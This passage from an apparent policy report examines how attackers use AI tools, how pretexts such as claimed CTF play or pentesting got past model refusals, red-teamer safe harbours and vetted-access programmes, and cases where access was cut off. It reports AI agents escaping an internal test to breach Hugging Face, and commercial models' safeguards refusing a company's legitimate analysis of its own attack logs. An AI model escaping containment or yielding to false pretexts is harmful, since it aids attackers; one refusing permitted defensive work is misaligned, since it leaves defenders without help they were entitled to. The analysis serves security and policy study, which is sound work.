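| Amazon, Gambit and NorForge on Cairn | 2 campaigns and 3 criminal groups | Unclear | All |
| ARTEX campaigns | 4 | Mainly DeepSeek in one, Claude Code agents in another, unclear in two | All |

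These figures don't show how often attackers in general use released tools. The investigations of Cairn and ARTEX started from the tool, so every case involved a released tool. Anthropic started from attackers, but it chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical.

The figures also don't show how many attackers ran a model privately. Anyone can download DeepSeek or GLM, but many people use them through a paid service, and Unit 42's count doesn't separate the two. In the campaign against 200 organisations, CrowdStrike found that ARTEX's planning agents consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens during a single intrusion. A home computer that reads 500 tokens a second would need about 32 days to process that much, and the known campaign lasted less than two weeks. The attacker could have saved time by reusing text that the model had already processed or by renting a large server. Still,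 none of these cases clearly involved someone working alone with a laptop and a downloaded model, which is what critics of open practice often picture.

A host may not know who its users are, either. Three of the six groups Anthropic described used API keys stolen from its customers to run attacks, and the hacktivist did so for a month. The vendor sees this activity under an innocent company's name, and if it cancels the key, the attacker can switch to another. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets also sell jailbroken models. The argument that a host can exclude bad users is much weaker if those users can steal somebody else's access or buy it cheaply.

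### Attackers who claim to be testing

Every Cairn job that Unit 42 examined was falsely labelled as authorised testing. According to the FBI, DeepSeek's cheap Flash models are popular among ARTEX attackers partly because they have no observable guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing.

The claim has also worked on closed models. Google described an attacker who asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system he had already broken into. Gemini declined, but gave him useful information after he said he was playing in a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, this China-linked attacker then began other requests with "I am working on a CTF problem" and got advice on phishing and on attacking software. An Iranian group posed as university students with final projects to finish, but still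 revealed details of its own operation to Google.

Such stories are effective because they are usually true. Students do have projects, and capture-the-flag players do ask how to break into systems. An agreement between the tester and the system's owner makes a penetration test lawful, and a model can't verify that agreement from a prompt.

A hypothetical example shows how hard this makes the host's job. Suppose 1,000 users ask for help with attacks, 10 of them are criminals, and all 1,000 claim to have permission. The host can't use that claim to identify the criminals. If the host also has a detector that catches 9 of the 10 criminals and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest users, it will flag about 50 honest users along with the 9 criminals. Roughly five in six of the flagged users will be honest.

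This is less of a problem for a hosted arena than for a general model vendor. The arena's operator supplies the target, so a user who lies about her intentions can attack only a fake inbox, although she may learn something from it. The risk of a mistaken ban is greatest for someone who connects an open environment to a commercial model, because criminals also send the vendor attack requests and claim they are part of an exercise.

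Hosts can look at more than the wording of a request. Anthropic found that the techniques people asked for distinguished its highest-risk users, but expects this sign to become less useful as AI-assisted attacks spread. It thinks a more useful sign will be the software that attackers build around a model to link the stages of an attack, but serious red teamers build similar software. In the cases it published, Anthropic banned accounts, added detection and shared information with authorities and other companies.

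Someone with a record of honest testing may still have bad intentions. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Two members of another group were undergraduates in China, and one member of the group had been an intern at a security company. They might well have passed checks on identity and employment.

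### The record of older security tools

Security researchers argued about releasing attack tools long before AI could use them. Metasploit, an open-source project that began in 2003, packages working attacks on known software flaws. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that lets testers imitate an intruder who has already broken into a network. Criminals use both, and their copies of Cobalt Strike are often pirated. Recorded Future (2021), in *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020*, found that the two tools accounted for about a quarter of the attack-control servers it detected that year. That share was clearly not marginal, although legitimate testers may have run some of the servers, and the number of servers doesn't show the number of attacks.

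There is less evidence on timing. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) studied flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them, and found that the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. The study doesn't separate the effect of disclosing a flaw from the effect of publishing ready-made attack code. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) gives a more relevant example, in which attackers exploited a flaw in the Ivanti Sentry gateway within 24 hours of someone publishing code that demonstrated it. We can't say how much time the code saved them, because we don't know how soon they would have written their own.

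As with these older tools, attackers adopted ARTEX quickly and withdrawing it achieved little. Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, can vet buyers and take legal action over pirated copies. It reported in 2025 that unauthorised copies in circulation had fallen by 80 per cent in two years, after it worked with Microsoft and a health-sector security group to shut them down. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests that persistent enforcement can work even after a tool has leaked. Such enforcement is harder with openly licensed code.

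The comparison with Metasploit is weaker in other respects, because ARTEX's agents make many of the decisions that Metasploit leaves to its operator. This should help people with less skill, the group that Shevlane and Dafoe worried about. The FBI believes that it does, and a Google researcher quoted by iTnews called the recent activity a warning shot from "skids", slang for unskilled hackers. The lone hacktivist that Anthropic described got into at least 14 of 42 targets, and the company thinks a campaign like that would have required a team a year earlier. These are experts' judgments, and nobody has compared similar attackers with and without the tools. Some of the known users, such as the China-linked spying groups, were probably skilled already.

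ARTEX also needs a model, which Metasploit never did, so the vendor of a hosted model can at least try to refuse its requests.

A learner who uses an AI red-teaming tool such as garak or PyRIT to make a model swear gains no access to anyone's network, but the attacks in these tools could stay useful for longer than those in Metasploit. A Metasploit attack fails once the target's owner installs the fix, whereas a model may remain vulnerable to a whole class of jailbreaks after its developer has blocked the best-known examples. The injection environment most like ARTEX would be a package that finds real agents on the internet and attacks them automatically. An exercise with its own fake inbox is much less like ARTEX.

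### The search for a case that began with practice

No published report appears to trace a real attack to a hosted red-teaming arena, a training lab or a tool such as garak or PyRIT. Anthropic's report describes the nearest case. A Russian-speaking group that had broken into hotel-booking and financial companies used prompt injection to get API keys for several companies' models from an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox. The group then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

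Practice in prompt injection teaches the same general skill, so the case confirms that criminals can benefit from such practice. Anthropic doesn't say how the group learned the skill. The members were experienced intruders before they turned to AI, and may have worked it out themselves or read about it. The sandbox was worth attacking only for the working keys inside it, so anyone who runs a test environment can make it a less attractive target by keeping working keys out.

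Evidence on whether attackers copy published jailbreaks is limited. Computer Weekly reported that Google had seen only a "handful" of attackers try publicly known jailbreak prompts on Gemini, and that these attempts took little effort or skill. That finding predates most of the events described here. If it still holds, the archives of winning prompts that some contests release are of limited direct use to criminals. But Google may have missed more skilful attempts, because vendors probably recognise a famous prompt more easily than a new one written by someone who has learned the technique.

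The lack of a real attack traced to practice in a red teaming environment is only weak evidence that such practice is harmless. Investigators recover attack tools and server logs, which rarely show where the attacker learned to use the tools. A hosted operator could gather better evidence by checking whether attacks tried on its platform are later used against real companies, but nobody could do this for private practice on a laptop.

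### What the records leave out

RUSI found that most documented misuse involved closed models, but this may reflect where misuse is detected more than which models criminals prefer. Suppose there are 1,000 misuse cases, half on hosted models and half on private machines. If hosts notice 20 per cent of their cases and investigators discover 1 per cent of the others, the public record will contain 100 hosted cases and 5 private ones. Hosted models will then appear to account for about 95 per cent of misuse when they account for half.

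Each AI company also sees only its own users. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so Anthropic's reports probably understate what the most capable attackers do. Victims' records don't make up for this, because an AI-assisted break-in often looks like any other. In one case, Sophos could establish AI use only because the attacker had left his development software on a device it could examine.

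Many of the best-documented attackers were careless. Amazon found a Cairn control panel that anyone on the internet could open, Gambit worked from an attacker's own server, and NorForge started from exposed panels. These accounts leave out attackers who protected their panels.

The totals are also uncertain, partly because several companies may have described the same attackers under different names. The FBI wrote that the ConnectWise attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, while iAfrica reports that the group tried to access that many and that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that the group had compromised. CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents but wouldn't say how many federal agencies they affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Security firms supply much of the detail, and they also sell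 protection against the attacks they describe.

The benefits are even harder to count. Someone who tests her own company with ARTEX, finds a default password and changes it will not appear in any threat report. Lawful use is occasionally reported. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* describes how the security company Tenzai used open-weight models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. Some of those flaws might otherwise have led to break-ins, but nobody knows how many.

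Using the break-even model from the theoretical discussion requires knowing how many attackers a release added and how much sooner it got flaws fixed. The reports give a rough idea of the number of added attackers but almost nothing on how much sooner flaws were fixed. It would help to compare break-ins at similar companies that did and didn't test themselves with these tools, but no such study seems to exist.

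## Who is allowed to test: terms of service, vetted access and testers' accounts

An honest tester and a criminal can send a model the same prompt, so a company that hosts a model has to decide whose attacks to tolerate. It can protect anyone who follows published rules, or admit only people whose identity it has checked. In 2024 researchers asked AI companies to protect testers who followed the rules, but by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI relied much more on identity checks. Passing those checks mostly lets people use a model to find flaws in other software rather than attack the model itself.

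### What testers faced in 2024

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues compared how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere treated outside testers. Their paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, records whether each company offered an API, gave researchers special access, paid for reports of flaws, promised not to sue, explained its bans and heard appeals.

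The terms of service for most popular systems prohibited jailbreaking, and companies could close a tester's account without giving a reason. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to hear appeals. Some companies offered a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and within stated rules. But most covered only traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith.

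Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't tell how many accounts there were or whether the companies had good reasons. They described one case, in which an artist found what he called a visual plagiarism problem in Midjourney's image generator, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. A suspension can cost a tester hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is hard when the company has also blocked the tester's credit card and email address.

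The paper also reports what its authors and their colleagues told one another about testing. Many waited to see what happened to the first people who tried something, then copied their methods. Some chose milder attacks than the ones they thought important, or shared results only with friends. They had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its research programme. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker also mentioned a worry that testers might hurt their chances of a job at the company they embarrassed.

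These were informal conversations, with no count of how many people held each view. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that their sample left out people who had been too worried to start, so the sample could understate the deterrent effect. People with a grievance may also have been keener to contribute, which would overstate the effect. Longpre and colleagues also noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

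They asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue testers who followed its disclosure rules, such as reporting flaws promptly, leaving other people's data alone and keeping details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also not close their accounts. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers beforehand, give them access through the organisation's API key and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, independent reviewers could hear appeals after a suspension.

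The argument for a legal safe harbour is that it would not help criminals, because anyone who broke the rules would lose the protection. That seems right for lawsuits, which happen after the event, but it is less convincing for protecting accounts from suspension. If a company leaves an account open while somebody extracts dangerous information, it can close the account later, but that person will still have the information. Longpre and colleagues recognised that the hard part of a technical safe harbour was telling researchers from attackers, which is presumably why they wanted independent bodies to vet people or review bans.

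More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The same group of researchers took the idea to the US government in June 2024. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that companies implicitly threatened to ban people who demonstrated safety flaws. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety. In its July 2024 policy on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd, OpenAI promised to protect research on "model issues" if testers followed its rules.

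*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. However, its comparison of the companies came from the 2024 paper, so it doesn't show whether their protections had changed since then.

### Permission to attack the model itself

In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still prohibited deliberately bypassing Claude's guardrails, such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection, without Anthropic's prior authorisation. A separate part of the policy allowed security research on computer systems that the tester owned or had permission to test. That exception applied only to the rules on breaking into computers, so it didn't clearly extend to attacks on Claude.

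The difference matters to the learner who sends a sock advertisement to her own email agent. She owns the agent and the inbox, but if the agent runs on Claude, the model belongs to Anthropic. The policy prohibits using prompt injection to make the model produce harmful output. Marking a sock sale as urgent is hardly harmful, so she would probably be fine. A more realistic exercise, where the injected message makes the agent leak a fake password, would be harder to classify.

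Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program offers successful applicants $1,000 in API credits for AI safety work but doesn't exempt them from the usage policy, so researchers can't rely on it for tests that the policy forbids (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). Anthropic acts when the share of an organisation's prompts that break its rules passes a threshold, and red teamers are likely to pass it sooner than other customers because they break the rules on purpose. Anthropic reviews applications monthly, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and doesn't explain rejections.

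Anthropic offers red teamers two other routes. In one, a researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process, after which the company labels the researcher's account. In 2024, researchers only suspected that personal connections helped, but this process makes them an official route to permission. It is a sensible way for Anthropic to manage risk, since its staff know these researchers, but it doesn't help a student or a stranger with a good idea.

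The other route is a bug bounty. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) accepts applications from anyone interested in jailbreaking and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across many different requests. Participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the same filters as the public version. But the programme focuses mostly on attacks that extract detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats, so it is a poor place for a beginner to practise.

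Participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. This restriction is easy to defend for findings about biological weapons, but it means that other vendors and learners get little from the work and that outsiders cannot check how quickly Anthropic fixes the jailbreaks people report.

Anthropic is more open about ordinary security flaws in its products. Its main bug bounty policy, from May 2026, says the company fully supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its confirmation first. Jailbreaks are outside that programme. The policy invites people who "encounter" one to report it by email, even though a rule forbids looking for them. It also keeps the language that Longpre and colleagues criticised two years earlier, which lets Anthropic alone decide who acted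 in good faith, though the company will generally presume good faith in people who follow its guidelines.

OpenAI's public programme covers more of what an AI red teamer is likely to practise. The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) announced in March, pays for prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or reveal private information. The attack must work at least half the time. This rule spares OpenAI from checking many attacks that worked by chance, but it also excludes some serious ones. An injection that works one time in five doesn't qualify, although it would hijack about 20 of every 100 agents that read it.

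OpenAI also leaves jailbreaks out of its public programme, but runs occasional private contests for them. One was the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April to June. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five questions about biological risks.

So the two companies pay for some classes of attack but not others. OpenAI pays any accepted applicant to hijack its agents, and both companies pay a selected few to defeat their biological safeguards. Neither bounty pays for the jailbreaks that most beginners start with, such as getting a model to swear, and OpenAI gives rude language as an example of what it doesn't want.

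For those, learners can use a hosted arena or an open-weight model. Longpre and colleagues found researchers making the same choice in 2024. Much of the researchers' work was on Meta's Llama 2, partly because they could download it and test it without risking an account. Meta's licence still allowed the company, at least on paper, to revoke permission to use the model.

### Vetted access for testing other software

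Vetted access gives approved people a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main programmes are for cybersecurity, where the usual safeguards can block legitimate work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced OpenAI's programme as a pilot in February, and the company now calls it Daybreak Trusted Access. In October Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three.

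| Programme and level | Work it covers | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 people |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people |
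| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Confirming flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Adults applying alone, and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing and controlled research on flaws | Organisations |

An independent researcher who applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* needs a paid account. She chooses individual verification, shows a physical passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. She then describes her security work and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. If it approves her, Claude will help with a wider range of defensive tasks. She can't apply for the level that covers penetration testing.

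Organisations must provide more evidence. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued software flaw, either of which must be in its own name. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and a recent example of its work. Applicants must also confirm that they run background checks and use devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level.

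OpenAI puts more of its checks before an individual's identity verification begins. According to its help page on Daybreak problems, OpenAI first requires an eligible paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key, a small device the user needs to log in. A passkey stored on a phone isn't enough. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the company Persona carries out the identity check, which includes government ID and signals about the applicant's device.

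Applicants must be 18 or over and live where the programme is available. OpenAI also considers how well they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is hard for them to predict or dispute. Customer support can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. Approved users can also lose access, as some did in August 2026 through an error by OpenAI, which they described in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026).

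Individuals can get adjusted safeguards for defensive work on a current model from Anthropic, but only on older models from OpenAI. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model of this kind. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue relaxes the refusals of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for individuals, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep the standard safeguards unless the user's organisation has Daybreak Red.

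Some of the rules guard against the theft of API keys, which helped several attackers described in Anthropic's threat report. Anthropic now makes organisations in its programme replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting ordinary API keys at any level of the programme. These rules protect only the vetted accounts, which are the ones an attacker would most want.

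Neither programme permits users to attack the provider's own model. Anthropic changes only its cybersecurity safeguards for approved users, and its usage policy still applies in full, including the ban on jailbreaking Claude. A company with Red Team Access may ask Claude to help attack its own payroll system, and presumably an AI agent it has built, but it needs separate permission to make Claude itself misbehave. OpenAI similarly limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and its usage policies still apply to approved users.

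Practice platforms can't easily pass this access on to learners. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the less restricted model themselves. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak users from sharing access with customers, but has a separate programme for partners. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, these partners can build the models into products for their clients. An arena might qualify as a partner, but it would need OpenAI's approval, so it would hardly be independent of OpenAI.

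OpenAI's *Red teaming* page offers large customers a managed service for attacking their own AI applications, and directs everyone else to the open-source framework Promptfoo. Customers may submit only systems they own or have permission to test.

### Safe harbours and the law

HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January as a standard version of the missing promise. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue, to waive some restrictions in its terms of service, and to support the researcher if someone else makes a legal claim over the authorised work. The safe harbor extends HackerOne's 2022 standard for ordinary software.

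The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a small shop builds a customer-service agent on Claude and adopts the safe harbour. The shop can promise not to sue a tester who hijacks the agent, but it can't waive Anthropic's rules. Every attack reaches Anthropic through the shop's account, so Anthropic could restrict the shop for breaches the shop invited. This problem would mostly disappear if the agent ran on an open-weight model on the shop's own server. The safe harbour is therefore most useful when a model's developer adopts it.

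A company can also adopt the AI safe harbour without inviting anyone to jailbreak its model. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide states that adoption doesn't change which systems a programme covers. Anthropic uses HackerOne for its bounties, but the public record of its May 2026 policy doesn't list the AI safe harbour among the protections. Anthropic had adopted the older standard for a separate disclosure programme, which no longer accepts reports (Anthropic, 2026).

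Without such a promise, a tester in the United States has to consider two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers access to a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers getting around the technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues thought AI developers could use either law to sue testers, though they considered the law complicated. They noted that OpenAI had already accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for the newspaper's copyright lawsuit.

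Testers have been less likely to face criminal charges since 2022, when the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne meant its framework to build on that change. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it defines good-faith research as work on security flaws. Hijacking an agent seems to fit that definition, but showing that a chatbot is biased may not, which is why Longpre and colleagues broadened it for their proposal.

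Supporters also asked for an exemption from section 1201 for research on the trustworthiness of AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. It accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms. A copyright exemption wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. That reasoning supports the 2024 proposal for a technical safe harbour.

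Legal protection for testers in Europe varies by country and mostly concerns ordinary hacking. Since 2023 Belgium has protected people who look for security flaws without the system owner's permission, provided they report what they find promptly and meet other conditions. Portugal adopted a similar exemption in December 2025. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 made unauthorised access a crime and gave researchers no specific defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one. These laws may protect a tester from prosecution, but they don't stop an AI company from closing her account.

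### People the rules leave out

Independent testers lose most from the present arrangements. They can get the defensive levels of vetted access, but the offensive levels require an employer or a business. A freelance penetration tester could set up a company, but Anthropic would expect it to have a second certified tester unless it had an accreditation or a credited flaw. People who specialise in attacking AI may find it hard to get credit for a flaw. OpenAI, for instance, doesn't assign jailbreaks entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, so finding a jailbreak in ChatGPT wouldn't produce the evidence that Anthropic accepts.

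Having an employer can also make access harder to get. OpenAI requires individual applicants to use its stronger account security, which it doesn't offer on company-managed accounts. An employee whose company hasn't applied must therefore use a personal account and may test only systems she has permission to attack. At Anthropic, only an owner or administrator can submit an organisation's application.

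Other people are excluded because of where they live, regardless of skill. Anthropic doesn't give researchers API access in countries where Claude is unavailable, and it bars residents of countries under US sanctions from its main bug bounty. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. These limits probably leave some languages less tested, because people often test models in the languages they speak. The 2024 paper cites research that found weaknesses in less widely used languages. Few of the people who could look for more of these weaknesses work at an AI company, and some live where they can't get an account.

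The age limit is easier to justify for tools that help with hacking. It would exclude the high-school pupils at the Baldwin School, but they did not need such a tool to practise jailbreaks. Identity checks may also put off adults who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a tester who hopes to work for the company.

Individuals face lower costs than small organisations because both companies sell monthly plans, although applicants to OpenAI must also own a security key. Users of Pro, Anthropic's cheapest eligible plan, must buy additional credits to run Mythos models. Small organisations have to pay for certificates, controlled devices and background checks before they know whether Anthropic will approve them.

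Anyone can learn the basics of AI red teaming without vetted access. But independent testers who want to choose their own question, test a leading commercial model and publish freely still depend mostly on the developer's goodwill. The 2024 proposals were meant to protect this smaller group.

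## Cases in which a vendor or government cut off access

People who have permission to use a model and follow its rules can still lose access without warning. In June 2026 a US government order cut off every customer's access to two Anthropic models. In July the safeguards on commercial models stopped a company from investigating a break-in on its own servers, and in August an error at OpenAI removed people from a programme that had already approved them. The July and August cases concerned people who wanted models for security work. Learners who practise attacking AI on commercial models depend on the same few companies, although none of the three cases centred on them.

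### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter applying export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

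The order also affected businesses that had built the models into their own products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might have to control access even when foreign staff reached a restricted model through an internal tool or agent that passed on their requests. A training platform with participants from several countries would presumably have the same problem.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read particular code and fix what was wrong with it. When the company tried the same tasks on less capable models,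 Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. By the marginal-risk test, the jailbreak added very little risk, though Anthropic stood to benefit from that result.

Many security experts agreed with the company. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reports that more than 40 people, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, signed a letter against the block within two days. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who led the group, told Axios that code demonstrating a flaw can serve as a blueprint for an attack, but that security teams use the same code to work out what to protect. He said only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

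These arguments are stronger against the Amazon report than against the worry that may have prompted the order. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind safeguards, and Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak. If a small bypass suggested that a larger one was near, it didn't matter much that other models could do what the small one allowed. But nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and the same worry applies to every powerful model that relies on safeguards. Anthropic argued that such a standard would halt nearly all new releases.

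The block also made the dispute harder to settle. Outside testers couldn't repeat the Amazon technique on Fable 5 while the model was off, so for almost three weeks the public had to rely on accounts from Anthropic, the government and people who had used the model during its three days of release. Outsiders could have kept testing an open-weight model, but nobody could have recalled it if the jailbreak had turned out to be serious.

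On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other partners, including foreign ones. Membership of a vetted programme had allowed the American partners to regain access a few days before the public, but it hadn't protected anyone from the original order.

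To restore access to the models, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. Ghaffary and Eastland add in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the episode raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to a model.

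At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners that the administration had approved, but it said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). For several days in late June, customers who had lost access to Anthropic's newest public model therefore couldn't switch to GPT-5.6 Sol unless they were among the approved partners.

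The episode also matters to red teamers because ordinary red teaming set it off. Someone who reports a jailbreak needs some idea of whether the report will lead to a patch or a national ban. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started drafting a severity scale with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It would probably score high on ease of use, because it required little more than an ordinary request. Its overall rating would therefore depend on how the scale combines the scores, which the June proposal left open. Some of the companies drafting the scale also develop models that it will be used to judge.

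### Hugging Face's refused logs

Hugging Face runs a large public library of AI models and datasets. In mid-July an AI agent used a malicious dataset to break into part of the company's production systems, where it collected credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. (OpenAI later established that its own models, which had escaped from an internal test, were responsible.) The agent took thousands of actions, some of them decoys, and the security team had to find out what it had actually reached.

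According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its team first sent the logs to leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on the company's own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The team reconstructed the timeline in hours, rather than the days Hugging Face would normally expect. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

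Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused. Fortune (2026) later identified them as Anthropic's, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, names Claude Opus and Fable. Fable had returned two weeks earlier with a stricter classifier. Anthropic had accepted that this classifier would refuse more legitimate work, and adding it helped end the government's block on selling Fable. Nobody has shown that the classifier caused the refusals Hugging Face reported, and Fable's original filters were already meant to stop ambiguous security requests.

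Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a company in the middle of an attack can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code or flagging its account, and that open models avoid both problems. Hugging Face's business is built around open models, so the story was good publicity for it. In its own, more restrained disclosure, the company said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

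That advice is sound, but it is easier for Hugging Face to follow than for most companies because it already had the servers and staff to run a large model at short notice. One reader asked beneath the disclosure whether a smaller firm could manage with a much smaller model. Hugging Face's experience doesn't show whether one could, because the post doesn't compare GLM-5.2 with anything smaller.

Vetted access might also have prevented the problem. OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its Trusted Access programme by 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), but only after the team had analysed the logs. OpenAI's approval also wouldn't have changed how Claude responded, because it has no effect on Anthropic's safeguards. A company that wants to rely on vetted access has to apply to each provider in advance, and its approvals must still be valid when it needs them.

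Governments could also remove the open alternative. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models it had tried first. He accepts that Chinese models may contain backdoors. His argument is strongest for models that have no American equivalent, since Hugging Face could otherwise have used a US open-weight model of similar ability.

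### The August loss of vetted access

On 19 August, users began reporting in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue. This is the level of OpenAI's vetted access open to individuals. According to the posts, the page where they had verified their identity showed the option to start verification again. One user had passed the checks eight days earlier, and another had used the service for more than a month.

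OpenAI replied in the thread that a "technical issue" had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would have to verify themselves again. It said it had emailed them instructions and was making sure the problem didn't recur. The company didn't say how many users lost access or explain the fault.

The repair also failed for some users. Several wrote that the new check rejected them although nothing about their accounts had changed, and one said that after three rejections the site wouldn't let them try again. Support staff told another user that OpenAI's error had caused the loss of access and told them to reapply. When that application failed, staff said they couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Nobody in the thread reported getting access back, although people who did would have had less reason to post.

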